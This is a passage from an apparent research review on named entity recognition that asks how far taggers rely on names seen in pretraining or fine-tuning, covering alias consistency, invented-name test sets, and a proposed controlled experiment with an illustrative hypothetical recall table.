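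The gap is smallest in CoNLL03, at 4 to 8 points. News names may be easy to recognise by their form, as the results with older taggers suggest, or GPT-4o's pretraining data may have included most of the names or the labelled test file. Both explanations predict a small gap, so splitting names by whether they appear in the training set can no longer distinguish between them.

### One entity under several names

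Counting pretraining exposure also requires deciding what to count, because a model may have read a lot about a person under one name and very little under another. Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, tested whether 13 models could answer the same question about the same entity under different names. They took the alternative names from Wikipedia's redirects, which send a reader who types "NYT" to the article on *The New York Times*. Their dataset has 14,672 facts and 15,888 alternative names attached to them.

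Pythia 12B, an open model, correctly gave David Guetta's occupation as DJ but gave actor for Jack Back, one of Guetta's pseudonyms. Conversely, it wrongly gave José García Castro's sport as baseball but correctly gave soccer when the question used his footballing name, Pepillo II. In an earlier check on another set of questions, changing the name switched Pythia's answer between right and wrong in 23.7% of cases.

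All the models were fairly stable when only the spelling, an accent or the punctuation changed. They were less stable with pseudonyms, birth names and especially initials. Common misspellings mostly fell in between. Within the same family, larger models tended to be more consistent, but none was perfectly consistent.

For models with open pretraining data, Nishida and colleagues counted how often the text mentioned each entity under any name, and how often under the name used in the question. Because the two counts are related, they calculated each one's correlation with accuracy while holding the other constant. For Pythia 12B, the correlation was 0.14 for mentions under any name and 0.07 for mentions under the name in the question. The second correlation fell to about zero (−0.01) when the question used the title of the entity's Wikipedia article. Training on text about an entity under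 one name thus partly helps a model answer questions that use another name.

These correlations are weak. They cover only the 4,284 of 30,560 combinations of fact and name in which a program had found the name at least once in the text, so they do not describe names that are new to a model. Answering a question about someone's occupation also takes more knowledge than tagging the name as a person. A tagger may label "Jack Back" correctly because "Jack" is a common first name.

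Still, the two stages of training seem to differ. Kim and Kang's results on synonyms suggest that fine-tuning labels do not link two names for the same disease or drug, but pretraining text does link them, in sentences that introduce a drug by both its brand name and its chemical name. A large model may therefore recognise a name that is absent from its fine-tuning data and rare in its pretraining text. Characters in the *Mahābhārata* have many epithets, so neither how often a name appears nor how often the character is mentioned would fully measure Gemini's exposure to that name in pretraining.

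### Tests that would separate exposure from generalisation

The simplest way to make sure that a model has never seen a name is to invent it. Two recent datasets for testing question answering over documents do this at scale. The program that generates *NeoQA* (2025), a dataset of fictional news events, looks up each name in Wikipedia and requests a new one until the search finds no match. *MemoReason* (2026) replaces the real names in documents under stricter rules. Its instructions forbid existing first names, surnames and place names, even combined with invented ones, and require every name to be pronounceable in English.

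Both methods have drawbacks for NER. A name that Wikipedia lacks may still occur elsewhere on the web, since most people's names do. The stricter rules avoid this problem but also remove the parts of a name that readers normally use. Readers can easily tell from the name "Linda" that an unfamiliar Linda is a person, and a tagger that uses the same clue is generalising reasonably. If a model fails on a name with no familiar part, the cause may be the name's odd form rather than its absence from pretraining. The experiments with scrambled names showed how much BERT relies on form.

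Names that appeared after a model's pretraining ended, as "COVID-19" did for BioBERT, are more natural. But these names come with new topics and are new only for a time, as those in WNUT17 were. Researchers would need a fresh test set for each new generation of models.

A model also does not know every name from before its cutoff. Li and Shi (2026), in *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, asked 36 models what they knew about 4,685 people, projects and other named things, and counted an answer only if it included a specific correct fact that was not in the question. On average, 12% of the models recognised an International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallist, and 9% recognised a contributor listed in the documentation of OpenAI's GPT-5. For invented people, the figure was 2% or less. If the older names were obscure, comparing names from before and after the cutoff would therefore understate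 the effect of familiarity. However, a model that can state no fact about a medallist may still know that the string is a person's name.

Combining invented names with fine-tuning would separate the two kinds of exposure. Researchers could put half of the invented names into the fine-tuning data and hold back the rest, do the same with well-known real names, and test all of them in the same sentences. Suppose that recall came out like this:

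| | In the fine-tuning data | Not in the fine-tuning data |
|---|---|---|
| Well-known real names | 97% | 94% |
| Invented names | 95% | 80% |

An ordinary comparison of seen and unseen names would draw mainly on the first row, where the gap would be only 3 points. In the second row, memorising names in fine-tuning would add 15 points, because pretraining supplies no knowledge of them. The 14-point difference in the last column would combine the benefit of a name having appeared in pretraining with the effect of any difference in form between real and invented names.

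Researchers could remove the difference in form by controlling the pretraining as well. They could continue pretraining two copies of an open model such as Pythia on unlabelled articles that are identical except for the names, using half of the invented names for one copy and the other half for the second. Both copies would then be fine-tuned identically as taggers on data with none of these names. Each name would have appeared in only one tagger's pretraining, so any consistent difference in how the two taggers labelled it in the same sentence would come from that exposure alone.
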